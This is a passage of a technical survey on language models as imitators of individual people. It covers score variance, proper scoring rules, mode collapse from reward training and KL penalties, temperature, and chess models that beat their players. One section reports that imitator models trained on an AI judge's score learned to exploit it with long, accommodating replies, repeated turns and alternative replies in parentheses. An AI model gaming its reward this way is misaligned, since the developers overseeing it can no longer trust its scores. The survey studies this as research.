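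The models' answers varied far too much to be typical answers and too little to be faithful draws. Perfect typical answers would have 0.19 of the variance of human answers, and faithful draws would have all of it. Gemini's answers had 0.87 and GPT-5-mini's had 0.62. The profile explained about 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with 19% in people's, so the models' answers depended much more on a person's stated values than people's opinions do.

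This exaggeration increases the squared error. In units of the human variance, the error is 1.00 for giving everyone the average answer to each question, 0.81 for giving the true average answer for each person's profile, and 1.62 for drawing at random from the true distribution of answers for that profile. A rough calculation from the study's averages puts Gemini at about 1.4 and GPT-5-mini at about 1.2, even after correcting each model's overall level. By this measure, both would predict individuals less accurately than an imitator that ignored the profiles and gave everyone the average answer.

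The overall level of the models' answers was often wrong too, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Before Suchecki and Florès corrected for this, Gemini's answers were slightly farther from the typical answer than people's own answers were, and GPT-5-mini's were only slightly closer. The models also gave their most common answer far more often than people gave theirs. The gap was largest for interest in politics, where the models chose "quite interested" for 80% and 89% of respondents, compared with 33% of people who chose it themselves. A fifth of people said they were not at all interested, an answer the models gave about once in a thousand times.

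To test whether repeated sampling would restore the missing variety, Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini to answer as each of 1,000 people three times. The variance between runs was 0.098 of the human variance, or 12% of the 0.808 that the profiles left unexplained. They conclude that repeated sampling does not recover the individual. This is right for a user who wants the range of people behind a profile. But the 0.808 includes lasting differences between people who share a profile, so it is too strict a standard for imitating one person. If lasting differences account for 70% of the human variance, one person's own variation accounts for the other 30%, and the variance between the model's runs was about a third of that.

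### Scoring probabilities as well as answers

All these tests score a single answer, but in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models on both single answers and stated probabilities. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The models received only a few demographic facts about each person. The study mainly compared them with a lookup table, built from half of the survey data, that shows what proportion of people with similar demographics gave each answer.

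No model beat the lookup table on accuracy, log loss or the Brier score. Accuracy is the share of exact matches and favours giving the most likely answer, while the other two measures favour giving the true probabilities. The next table shows the results for the two strongest models when they stated a probability for each option, with the lookup table's score after the slash. To calculate accuracy, Chen and colleagues treated the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

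| Survey and model | Accuracy | Log loss (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% / 58.9% | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.50 |
| General Social Survey, Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2% / 58.9% | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
| World Values Survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.7% / 38.8% | 1.88 / 1.85 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| World Values Survey, Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% / 38.8% | 1.94 / 1.85 | 0.82 / 0.74 |

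The choice of measure affects how bad the models look. On the World Values Survey, Sonnet was 11 percentage points less accurate than the lookup table, but its log loss was only 0.03 higher, which means the probability it gave to people's actual answers was about 3% lower on a geometric average. Sonnet often gave the highest probability to the wrong option, but it spread its probability over the options nearly as well as the table did. A user would therefore have good reason to prefer the table for predicting the most likely answer, but would lose less by choosing the model for a distribution. The Brier score shows a wider gap than log loss does, so two proper scores can give different impressions of how serious a shortfall is, even when the same forecast would be ideal under both.

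The benchmark also supports the advice to get a distribution first and choose an answer from it later. When Chen and colleagues asked Sonnet for a single answer to the World Values Survey questions, it was right 23.6% of the time, compared with 27.7% when they took the top option from its stated probabilities. The match with the population's answers improved far more, with the gap falling from 0.27 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). On the American survey, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 was very slightly less accurate this way.

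A good match with the population can hide large errors about groups. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the models' answers they explained up to 67%. A company that used the models to find the group that felt most strongly about something would choose the wrong one at least half the time.

These proper scores measured how well the models predicted the opinions of a type of person. Researchers could score a digital twin's probabilities in the same way, question by question, against one person's answers.

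### People with unusual scores

An imitator can also get a good average score by answering as if everyone were ordinary. To check for this, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people. Each model, run at temperature 0, filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The researchers compared the trait scores, from 1 to 5, with the person's real ones, and calculated the error separately for people in the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter of each trait.

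GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50, lower than the 0.68 from drawing a score at random from a large survey's distribution. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open people, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open. This pattern suggests that GPT-4 rated almost everyone as very open, which kept its average error low because most people in the sample were. Without any posts to read, its average error was still only 0.58. Gemma, a much smaller model, had a slightly lower error without the posts (0.47) than with them (0.49).

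The random draw is a weak baseline. Scoring by average distance favours central answers, so an imitator that gave everyone the survey's average score would usually beat the draw without reading any posts. A better baseline is the same models' answers without the posts, and compared with those, the posts helped only in some cases. One of the larger gains was for Llama 3.1 on agreeableness, where the error fell from 1.33 to 0.68.

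Splitting people by their real scores also has a drawback, because even the best possible forecaster does worse at the extremes. Suppose people's posts explain half of the variance in a trait. For people who score one point below average, the best prediction is typically only half a point below. An imitator that made more extreme predictions would do better on unusual people but worse overall. We should therefore expect larger errors at both ends from good central answers based on limited information. GPT-4's lopsided errors are harder to explain this way.

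When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts, GPT-4's questionnaire answers were more clearly consistent with those scores than the other models' answers were, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Its main difficulty may have been learning about the person from the posts, rather than acting on what it knew. All four models are several generations old, so the study is more useful as a guide to testing imitators than as evidence of how good current ones are.

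### Imitating Daniel Dennett

A researcher has to come up with an answer rather than choose from a few options, as survey respondents do. The best-known test on an individual thinker is in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained GPT-3, a model released in 2020, further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five.

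The model generated the other four answers in each set at a temperature of 0.7. The team excluded some outputs for length but did not choose among the rest for quality. The test therefore comes close to measuring ordinary samples, though the low temperature made them somewhat more predictable than faithful draws from the model.

Strasser (2023) reports in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* that 25 experts on Dennett's work correctly identified his answer 51% of the time and readers of a philosophy blog 48%, while ordinary participants were close to the 20% expected from random guessing. The experts would have scored the same if they had recognized Dennett's answer with certainty in 39% of cases and guessed in the rest. A plagiarism checker found only 5% similarity between the model's answers and a collection of texts that included its training data, so the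 model was not copying long passages.

This kind of test favours a faithful imitator. If the model's answers came from Dennett's own distribution, nobody could pick out his real answer more than 20% of the time on average. The test also exposes a lack of variety, because it shows four of the model's answers side by side, and four nearly identical answers would make the fifth stand out. An imitator that gave only Dennett's most likely answer could therefore fail, even if each answer might seem authentic alone. An imitator that gave only his best possible answers could also fail, if experts noticed that they were too consistently good.

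The test still measures what readers can recognize. An answer could have Dennett's style and favourite examples without following his reasoning, and half of the experts' choices were wrong even with an early model. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model could have helped Dennett with a problem he had not solved. The experts judged which answer was his, so a better argument from the model would have counted only if it also sounded like him.

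*MirrorMind* (2025) introduces a newer benchmark, Sci-Twin, which tests a model on scientists' research rather than their style. It covers 200 randomly chosen authors from many fields, with 30 to 60 publications each. Half of the 16 questions for each author are about what the author has worked on. For the other half, the model sees the author's recent papers and picks the next one from ten options. A language model wrote the title and summary for each option, which makes it harder to recognize the author from their wording.

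This is closer to what an alignment team would want to know about an imitated researcher, but it rewards the mode, because only one option is right. A model could also do well by choosing the paper most like the scientist's earlier ones, but it would then fail when the scientist changed direction. Published papers leave out ideas the scientist tried and dropped, or never had time to pursue, even though those ideas are part of their output distribution. Picking a paper from a list is also much easier than thinking of it.

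### What one answer per question can test

Dennett and most of the people in these studies answered each question once, and we can learn very little about a distribution from one answer. For example, if the researcher proposes B, an imitator with the true probabilities gets the same log score as one that swaps the probabilities of A and D.

Asking many different questions can reveal errors in an imitator's probabilities that a single question can't. Suppose the researcher answers a series of unrelated questions, each with four options and the same true probabilities, though not always in the same order. An imitator that always gives the likeliest option 97% and the others 1% each will usually fall clearly behind the truthful imitator on log loss after about seven questions. An imitator that gives every option 25% is harder to detect. It does worse than the truthful imitator by only 0.11 nats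 per question on average, and that gap takes about 64 questions to reach twice its standard error. If the questions are closely related, an imitator's mistakes will tend to occur together, so the test will need more questions.

Testers can check calibration in the same way. They collect 100 answers, each to a different question, that the imitator gave a probability of 70%, and count how many match the person's answers. A calibrated imitator should be right about 70 times, give or take 9. If it is right only 55 times, it is overconfident. With only ten answers, anything from four to ten right would be consistent with calibration, so asking one philosopher ten questions could not have shown whether the model was calibrated, even if it had stated probabilities.

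An imitator can pass this test even if the person's answers never vary, because its probabilities may reflect missing information about the person. Only repeated answers to the same question can separate this case from real variation. A researcher who really chooses the likelier of two options 70% of the time should give the same answer twice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the researcher repeats 95% of their answers, and not from memory, most of the imitator's uncertainty comes from missing information. Studies that collect retest data to normalize their accuracy scores could use the same data for this check, provided their imitators gave probabilities.

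An imitator's probabilities for rare ideas remain hard to test. If it gives 1,000 separate ideas a probability of 1% each, the person should produce about ten of them, which is enough to notice if the true rate is several times higher or lower. For ideas with a probability of one in ten thousand, the same check would require 100,000 ideas. No researcher has left a record long enough for that, so anyone who draws thousands of samples in search of an exceptional idea relies on probabilities that nobody has been able to check against the person.

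## Whether trained models can reproduce a person's variety

Likelihood training is meant to make a model match the whole distribution of outputs, but developers usually train it further to turn it into an assistant. The resulting model often shows mode collapse, a loss of variety that makes repeated samples nearly the same. An imitator built on such a model may be unable to sample faithfully from a person's distribution of outputs, even if its developer wants it to.

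### From matching text to maximizing a reward

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by a vast number of writers, using log loss. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on examples of good assistant replies. The model is still learning to match a distribution, but a much narrower one, with fewer voices and often only one reply to each request.

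In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt instead of learning to match existing text. A person, another model or an automatic check scores the replies. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

This last stage maximizes the expected reward, Σ q r, where q is the model's probability for each reply and r is the reply's reward. Under log loss, an imitator of the researcher benefits from giving approach D a 10% probability, because the researcher sometimes proposes D. But if A has the highest reward, moving any probability from D to A raises the expected reward, so the model that maximizes it always proposes A.

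A tie for the highest reward may not save the variety. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model that chooses directly among outcomes. They prove that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

q₁a₁ − q₂a₂,

where a is the amount by which an outcome's reward beats the current average. Suppose A and D both earn 1, while B and C earn 0. At the researcher's probabilities the average reward is 0.5, so A and D both beat it by 0.5. The term for A is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the term for D is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A therefore gains on D although they are equally good, simply because the model proposes A more often. The drift slows as B and C disappear, but it does not stop while they have any probability left. (If all four approaches earned the same reward, nothing would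 beat the average and the probabilities would stay put.)

### Penalties for drifting away

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. The penalty is a weight β times the reverse KL divergence from the starting distribution p. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the distribution that maximizes the result:

q(a) ∝ p(a) exp(r(a)/β).

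It concludes that this prevents mode collapse, because every output that had some probability keeps some. Those outputs do keep some probability, but the amount can be tiny. Suppose the model starts with the researcher's true probabilities, approach A earns a reward of 1, and the other approaches earn 0. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies A's share by e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the others.

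Using forward KL in the penalty seems an obvious repair, since forward KL punishes an imitator for neglecting things the person does. The best distribution is then q(a) = β p(a)/(λ − r(a)), with λ chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. It also collapses, though more slowly:

| Weight of the penalty, β | A and D under a reverse KL penalty | A and D under a forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
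| 1 | 64.4% and 5.9% | 63.2% and 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% and 0.001% | 94.2% and 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 100% and practically 0% | 99.4% and 0.1% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can cause mode collapse whichever direction of KL the penalty uses. The direction matters less than the size of the rewards relative to the penalty.

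When A and D tie, both formulas keep them in their original proportion of four to one, which is what an imitator needs. But a real model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that under a weak penalty, such a model will give up variety for even a slight gain in its success rate. Suppose the closest the model can get while keeping both approaches is to propose A 79.2% of the time, D 19.8% and the worthless B 1%. Always proposing A would raise the reward by 0.01 and the KL divergence by 0.27 nats, so it scores higher overall whenever the penalty weight β is below about 0.036, and weights of 0.01 or less are common.

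### A judge's score against the log score

The developer of an imitator could reward it for likeness instead of helpfulness. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared this approach with likelihood training. Using about 11,000 everyday conversations between two people, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to produce the next reply.

In two versions, a language model judge compared each attempt with the real reply. It awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one more for including all the same information. Two other versions maximized the log probability of the real reply. Within each pair, one model answered directly and the other wrote some reasoning first.

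Gandhi and colleagues combined reasoning with likelihood training by treating the reasoning as a hidden variable. The model writes reasoning z about the conversation x and gets a higher reward the more probable z makes the real reply y. Training maximizes the average of log p(y | x, z) over the model's own reasoning. This average can never exceed the true log p(y | x).

| Model | Mean log probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
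|---|---|---|
| Before this training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, reasoning as a hidden variable | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The log probabilities are evidently averages per token. If so, the starting model gave the tokens of a real reply a geometric mean probability of about 2.8%. Likelihood training raised this to 18%, or 29% with reasoning, while training on the judge's score lowered it to 1.2%, or 0.004% with reasoning.

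Meanwhile, the judge's scores kept rising, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The models had learned to exploit the judge by writing long, over-accommodating replies, repeating earlier turns, and adding alternative replies in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these tricks, but new ones appeared. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

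Even a perfect judge would still push the model away from the person's full range of replies, because a reward for similarity to the one recorded reply favours a central answer.

The damage may be smaller than the figure of −10.2 suggests. If Gandhi and colleagues scored each real reply after a single line of reasoning, a model that settles on one reply while reasoning will score badly even when its replies vary correctly. Suppose that, while reasoning, an imitator picks each approach as often as the researcher does, then gives the chosen approach a probability of 97% and each other approach 1%. When the researcher proposes A, the imitator's average log probability for A is −2.8, although it proposes A 39% of the time, which is a log probability of −0.9. The judge-trained model's failure in the human comparison is therefore useful separate evidence.

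That comparison was small. Two annotators each compared 100 replies from every model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate reply or declared a tie. With 200 judgments per model, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and more if the annotators tended to agree. Likelihood training probably improved on the starting model, but the gap between 47.25% and 49.75% could easily be chance. The annotators also saw only one of a model's replies at a time, so a model that always gave the same natural reply to a given conversation could have done just as well. The study tested conversation in general, and no model imitated a particular person.

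Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with imitators of specific people. Their data covered 26,000 users, including book reviewers, news commenters and people writing work emails. They trained a model using a judge's scores as the reward, both for its replies and for its descriptions of the user's stance, emotions and goals. A different judge tested the results on a scale from 0 to 100. Their method averaged 13.2, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model and 6.5 for likelihood training. The replies from likelihood training copied users' tone but often took the opposite side from the user.

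The two studies disagree partly because they test different targets. In each, the winning method was trained on something close to the measure used to judge it. A reply drawn faithfully from a person's range will sometimes contradict the one recorded reply, and a judge of similarity will score it lower. Wu and colleagues also had 111 people write a reply to a Reddit post and rate three imitations of their reply. Their method gave the most similar reply 41.4% of the time, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the alternatives, but they left the likelihood-trained model out of this test. They leave variety to future work. For a user who wants one reply that captures a person's position, their results favour training on a good judge's score, but they provide no evidence that such a model can produce the person's range of replies.

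### Models that can state a distribution but not sample from it

Models that collapse to one or a few answers may still contain information about the variety they fail to produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it settled on B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

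Asking the model to list the distribution's probabilities gave an average error of 0.03 over five such tasks, compared with 0.52 for sampling. The error is the share of probability that would have to move to correct the distribution. The prompt contained the right probabilities and the model only had to copy them, which makes this contrast less impressive.

Jang and colleagues' survey test is more informative. They took 100 questions from American opinion polls and had GPT-4o answer each as 100 different people, described by six facts such as age, education and party. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real poll. Asking GPT-4o once for the population's distribution of answers, without having it imitate anyone, reduced the error to 0.22. They also asked some of the imitated people the same question 50 times, and in 57% of these person-question pairs the answer never changed.

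Some of that consistency may be right for an individual, since people mostly give the same answers when surveyed again. But six facts describe a large group, and a model that sampled faithfully from that group would give widely varying answers. Matching the imitated people to those who had answered each poll question did not reduce the error, so the wrong mix of people was not its cause.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in newer models. It compared sampled and stated distributions with people's choices on nine tasks. The next table shows two of the tasks, first moves in economic games (from 0 to 100) and answers to a personality questionnaire (from 1 to 5). Each figure is the average distance that probability would have to move for the model's distribution to match people's, so lower is better.

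| Model | Games, sampled | Games, stated | Questionnaire, sampled | Questionnaire, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, reverses the pattern. It ranked second of 20 models on sampled distributions and last on stated ones. The standard deviation of its answers was 93% of people's, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. So a language model can keep nearly all of a population's variety if its training rewards that. Centaur ranked 18th at predicting individuals, probably in part because such measures favour central answers.

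Another comparison in the benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method. Socrates is a family of models fine-tuned on social-science data. Huang and colleagues tested versions made by supervised fine-tuning and versions made by DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others. On the questionnaire, the distance for the Llama-based versions was 0.55 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after DPO, and for the Qwen-based versions it was 0.69 and 1.01. Accuracy on individuals was almost the same within each pair, at about 24%.

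### Pretrained models as imitators

If later training causes the loss, a developer could build the imitator on a pretrained model. Jang and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on simple sampling tasks. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage, the error was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

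Reward maximization cannot be the only cause, because the error also rose at the supervised stage, and the public description of Mistral's training does not include reinforcement learning. More training is not harmful in itself, since a version of Qwen trained further on computer code, without instructions, sampled about as well as the original. A likely explanation is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the distribution of an ideal assistant's replies.

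A model whose answers vary little has an advantage when people give nearly the same answer. Across 13 pairs of models, *SimBench* (2025) found that instruction tuning improved predictions of group answers by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but worsened them where people disagree.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on free text in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They had matched pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models continue conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI assistants and travel planning. If a model imitated people exactly, their replies would be as predictable to it, on average, as its own. Pretrained models came close to this. Instruction-tuned models' own replies were very predictable to them, and people's replies were much less so.

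Kang and colleagues also used MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and gives a score near 1 only if each includes the kinds of text found in the other. Pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections, and instruction-tuned models scored much lower. In the travel-planning conversations, each user had a list of private preferences. People mentioned about 0.9 preferences per turn and pretrained models mentioned 0.9 to 1.2, but instruction-tuned models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6, with one answering "how are you" by stating a preference for outdoor seating.

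Pretrained models sometimes wander off the subject, and they can lose track of a speaker's aims in a long conversation. Kang and colleagues therefore tried a "tandem", in which a pretrained model writes several replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one without changing it. This kept nearly all the variety and matched the order of people's conversational moves better than either kind of model alone. However, the method is a form of best-of-n, so variety could fall again if the instruction-tuned model strongly favors certain kinds of reply.

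These results mostly concern variety across many people. Each conversation had only one real reply, so nobody knows how much that speaker's replies would have varied. Some of a pretrained model's variety may also reflect uncertainty about whom it is imitating.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to increase variety is to sample at a higher temperature. Jang and colleagues show why this fails for badly collapsed models. On some tasks, the scores of the top two options differed by more than 14 nats. A 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(70/30), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. The service they used allows at most 2, and at that temperature the second option would still come up less than once in a thousand draws.

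A developer who runs the model directly can set any temperature, and could fit it to a person's recorded answers by choosing the value with the best log score. But changing the temperature raises every probability to the same power, so it never changes the order of the options. Suppose an imitator gives B 90%, A 7%, C 2% and D 1%, although the researcher's most likely answer is A, with a true probability of 40%. Raising the temperature brings the imitator's probabilities closer together until each is about 25%, but B stays ahead of A throughout, and A never gets above about 25%.

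The options have to be in the right order, and the gaps between them also have to be in the right proportion. The overconfident imitator from earlier, with 97% on A and 1% on each other approach, reaches the correct 40% for A at a temperature of 6.6. The other three approaches then get 20% each. This makes D twice as likely as it should be and B too rare, because the imitator gave them the same probability and no temperature can separate them. A single temperature also has to work both for questions the researcher always answers the same way and for questions where their answer varies. For essays, applying a temperature of 6.6 to each token would produce gibberish.

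Varying the prompt works better than raising the temperature. Between calls, Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, reworded the question and changed where the description of the person appeared. This lowered the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36, while raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered it by less than a fifth as much. The gaps between imitated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety was more than noise. On open-ended questions, rewording alone made the answers considerably more varied. Developers still cannot use the method to determine how much variety is correct for one person.

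### Sampling from a stated distribution

A more precise remedy is to have the model state the probabilities and let a random-number generator make the draw. The results above support this for multiple-choice questions about populations, at least with general-purpose models. It removes the sampling failure but not the error in the stated probabilities, which can still be large. Jang and colleagues' figure of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the probability was on the wrong answers.

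For research ideas, the model would first have to list approaches the researcher might take. It could give each a probability, and the developer could then draw one and ask for a full proposal. But the list will contain only approaches the model produces when it makes lists, so D may be missing. These experiments also haven't shown that a model can state one person's probabilities as well as it can state a population's.

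Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, instead train the model to sample from the distributions it can state. The usual reinforcement learning method is hard to apply because only a group of samples can match a distribution, and if every sample gets the group's score, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues score each sample separately, based on whether the model produces that outcome too often or too rarely. The trained models matched target distributions they had not seen before much more closely and largely kept their other abilities.

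### Training to match the distribution

*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to survey respondents. In its simplest form, the reward for an answer is the share of real people who gave it minus the share of the model's samples that gave it. If the overconfident imitator were training towards the researcher's probabilities, proposing A would earn 0.40 − 0.97 = −0.57, and proposing B would earn 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. The rewards shrink to zero as the two distributions converge, so they don't push the model on towards a single answer.

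They calculated these shares separately for groups such as Republicans or people over 65, and added a reward for matching the individual's answer. The table compares this method with other ways of training the same small model, tested on new respondents but familiar questions. The last column shows how well the model's differences between groups correlate with the real ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Distance from groups' answers (lower is better) | Correlation of group differences |
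|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 |
| Reward for exact matches | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 |
| Forward KL | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Matching reward plus exact matches | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 |
| Same proportions for everyone, no model | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 |

Forward KL training matched the distributions almost perfectly, as theory predicts, but it did so by producing answers that barely depended on the respondent. Its results look much like the last row, which gives every respondent the overall proportions for the question. Its accuracy is lower partly because sampling normally reduces accuracy, but its poor results on group differences are a real fault. An imitator trained on many researchers' papers could fail in the same way, by reproducing the field's variety under each researcher's name. Ma and colleagues' method did better on group differences, but most of the distance remained,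 and on new questions the distance was only 14.6% smaller than with the exact-match reward.

Other methods keep a model's outputs varied but don't match how often the person would produce each one. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If each approach's reward were its worth, the model would propose D 62.5% of the time. That might suit someone looking for good ideas, but the researcher proposes D only 10% of the time.

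Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to reverse KL divergence, because maximizing reward amounts to minimizing reverse KL from a distribution concentrated on the highest rewards. They would prefer to minimize forward KL, but that requires samples from the reward-based distribution, which nobody can draw when a problem has 10^18 possible solutions. Instead, they match that distribution within each small group of the model's own attempts.

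An imitator's developer doesn't have that problem, since everything the researcher has written is a sample from the target. But forward KL doesn't guarantee variety if the model is repeatedly trained on its own output. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that sampling error can build up from round to round until the target itself loses its variety. For example, if none of a round's samples is D, the model has no examples of D to learn from in the next round. To prevent this, the developer has to keep training the model on the researcher's real work.

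Matching rewards like Ma and colleagues' also require data on how often each answer should appear. Polls provide this for groups, but a researcher who has answered each question once has no such data about themselves. The log score requires only the one answer. For free text by a single person, likelihood training on a pretrained model is therefore still the most direct way to aim for samples that follow the person's own distribution. The main obstacle is how little any one person has written.

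## Whether favouring likely outputs improves the work or removes the best ideas

Mode collapse and a low temperature both make an imitator favour a person's more likely outputs. This makes the copy less faithful, but it could improve the work. An imitator that always gives the most likely answer leaves out careless mistakes that the person makes once in twenty attempts, but it also leaves out insights that come equally rarely. The effect on the work depends on whether the person's more likely outputs are also their better ones.

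### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

In chess, the likelier moves are often the better ones. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to continue the written records of games that people had played on the website Lichess. Each model learned only from players up to a certain rating, a number that rises as a player wins. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. The training data included neither images of the board nor the rules. To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

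At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their players only at low temperatures. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its players at any temperature.

To find where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the first model had played at the low temperature, and sampled 100 alternatives to each move at temperature 1. The low temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, it raised the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This uneven gain fits the common view that a weak player does reasonably well until one serious blunder.

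Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In positions that came up more than 100 times, people's moves varied less as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. But their measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur. Another explanation is that a small model that isn't given the board position might reach its limit near 1500 whoever it learns from, since the other two models also stopped there.

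### Why sharpening can beat the best expert

Suppose that k experts contribute equally to the training data, and that a model learns their combined distribution exactly. If expert i's outputs are worth R_i on average, a draw from the model is worth

(R_1 + … + R_k)/k ≤ max R_i.

An average can't exceed its largest member, so a model that copies a mixture of experts exactly cannot beat the best of them. This is Zhang and colleagues' first proposition. The second says that if the mode of the combined distribution beats the best expert, so does sampling at every temperature below some threshold. (Their formula for temperature differs from the usual one, but both lead to the mode as the temperature approaches zero.)

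For example, suppose two experts each give the right answer 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the first gives wrong answer X and the second gives wrong answer Y. In their combined distribution, the right answer has a probability of 40% and each wrong answer has 30%. A model that always returns the most likely answer is then always right, although each expert is usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

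Sharpening also works when the experts have different specialities. Suppose ten experts answer questions that each have 20 possible answers. Each expert is always right in a different tenth of the subject and guesses at random elsewhere. On any question, the combined distribution gives the right answer a probability of 14.5% and each wrong answer 4.5%, so the most likely answer is always right, while each expert alone is right 14.5% of the time.

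*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the voting effect with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held independently chosen false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always took the most probable token. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

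They also describe an exception to the first proposition, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to write about every question. Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time about law and 10% about programming, and a programmer is the reverse. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples faithfully from the combined distribution is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Each person alone averages 50% across the two fields, so the model does better than either of them without sharpening.

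### Slips and habitual mistakes

An imitator of one person can't take a majority vote among several people, but Zhang and colleagues' third proposition covers a single expert who usually gives the best answer and sometimes picks at random. The expert's most likely answer is then always the right one. This holds even if the errors aren't perfectly random, as long as each wrong answer is less likely than the right one.

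Habitual mistakes behave differently. In the example with wrong answers X and Y, a sharpened copy of either expert would be wrong every time, because each has a favourite wrong answer. Here are two researchers who are both right 40% of the time:

| | Right at T = 1 | Right at T = 0.5 | Right at T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six wrong answers, 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One wrong answer, 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

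Lowering the temperature removes the first researcher's slips and makes the second researcher's mistake more common. A developer could not tell the two researchers apart by their success rates, and would have to know whether each one's wrong answers were scattered or repeated.

If an imitator is trained on many people's work and only a little of the target's, its distribution partly reflects the field as a whole, so sharpening moves it towards what most researchers would say. That removes one person's odd mistakes but leaves the ones the field shares. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often have the same misconceptions, in which case a majority vote is unreliable. The vote also discards approach D if only this researcher would have thought of it.

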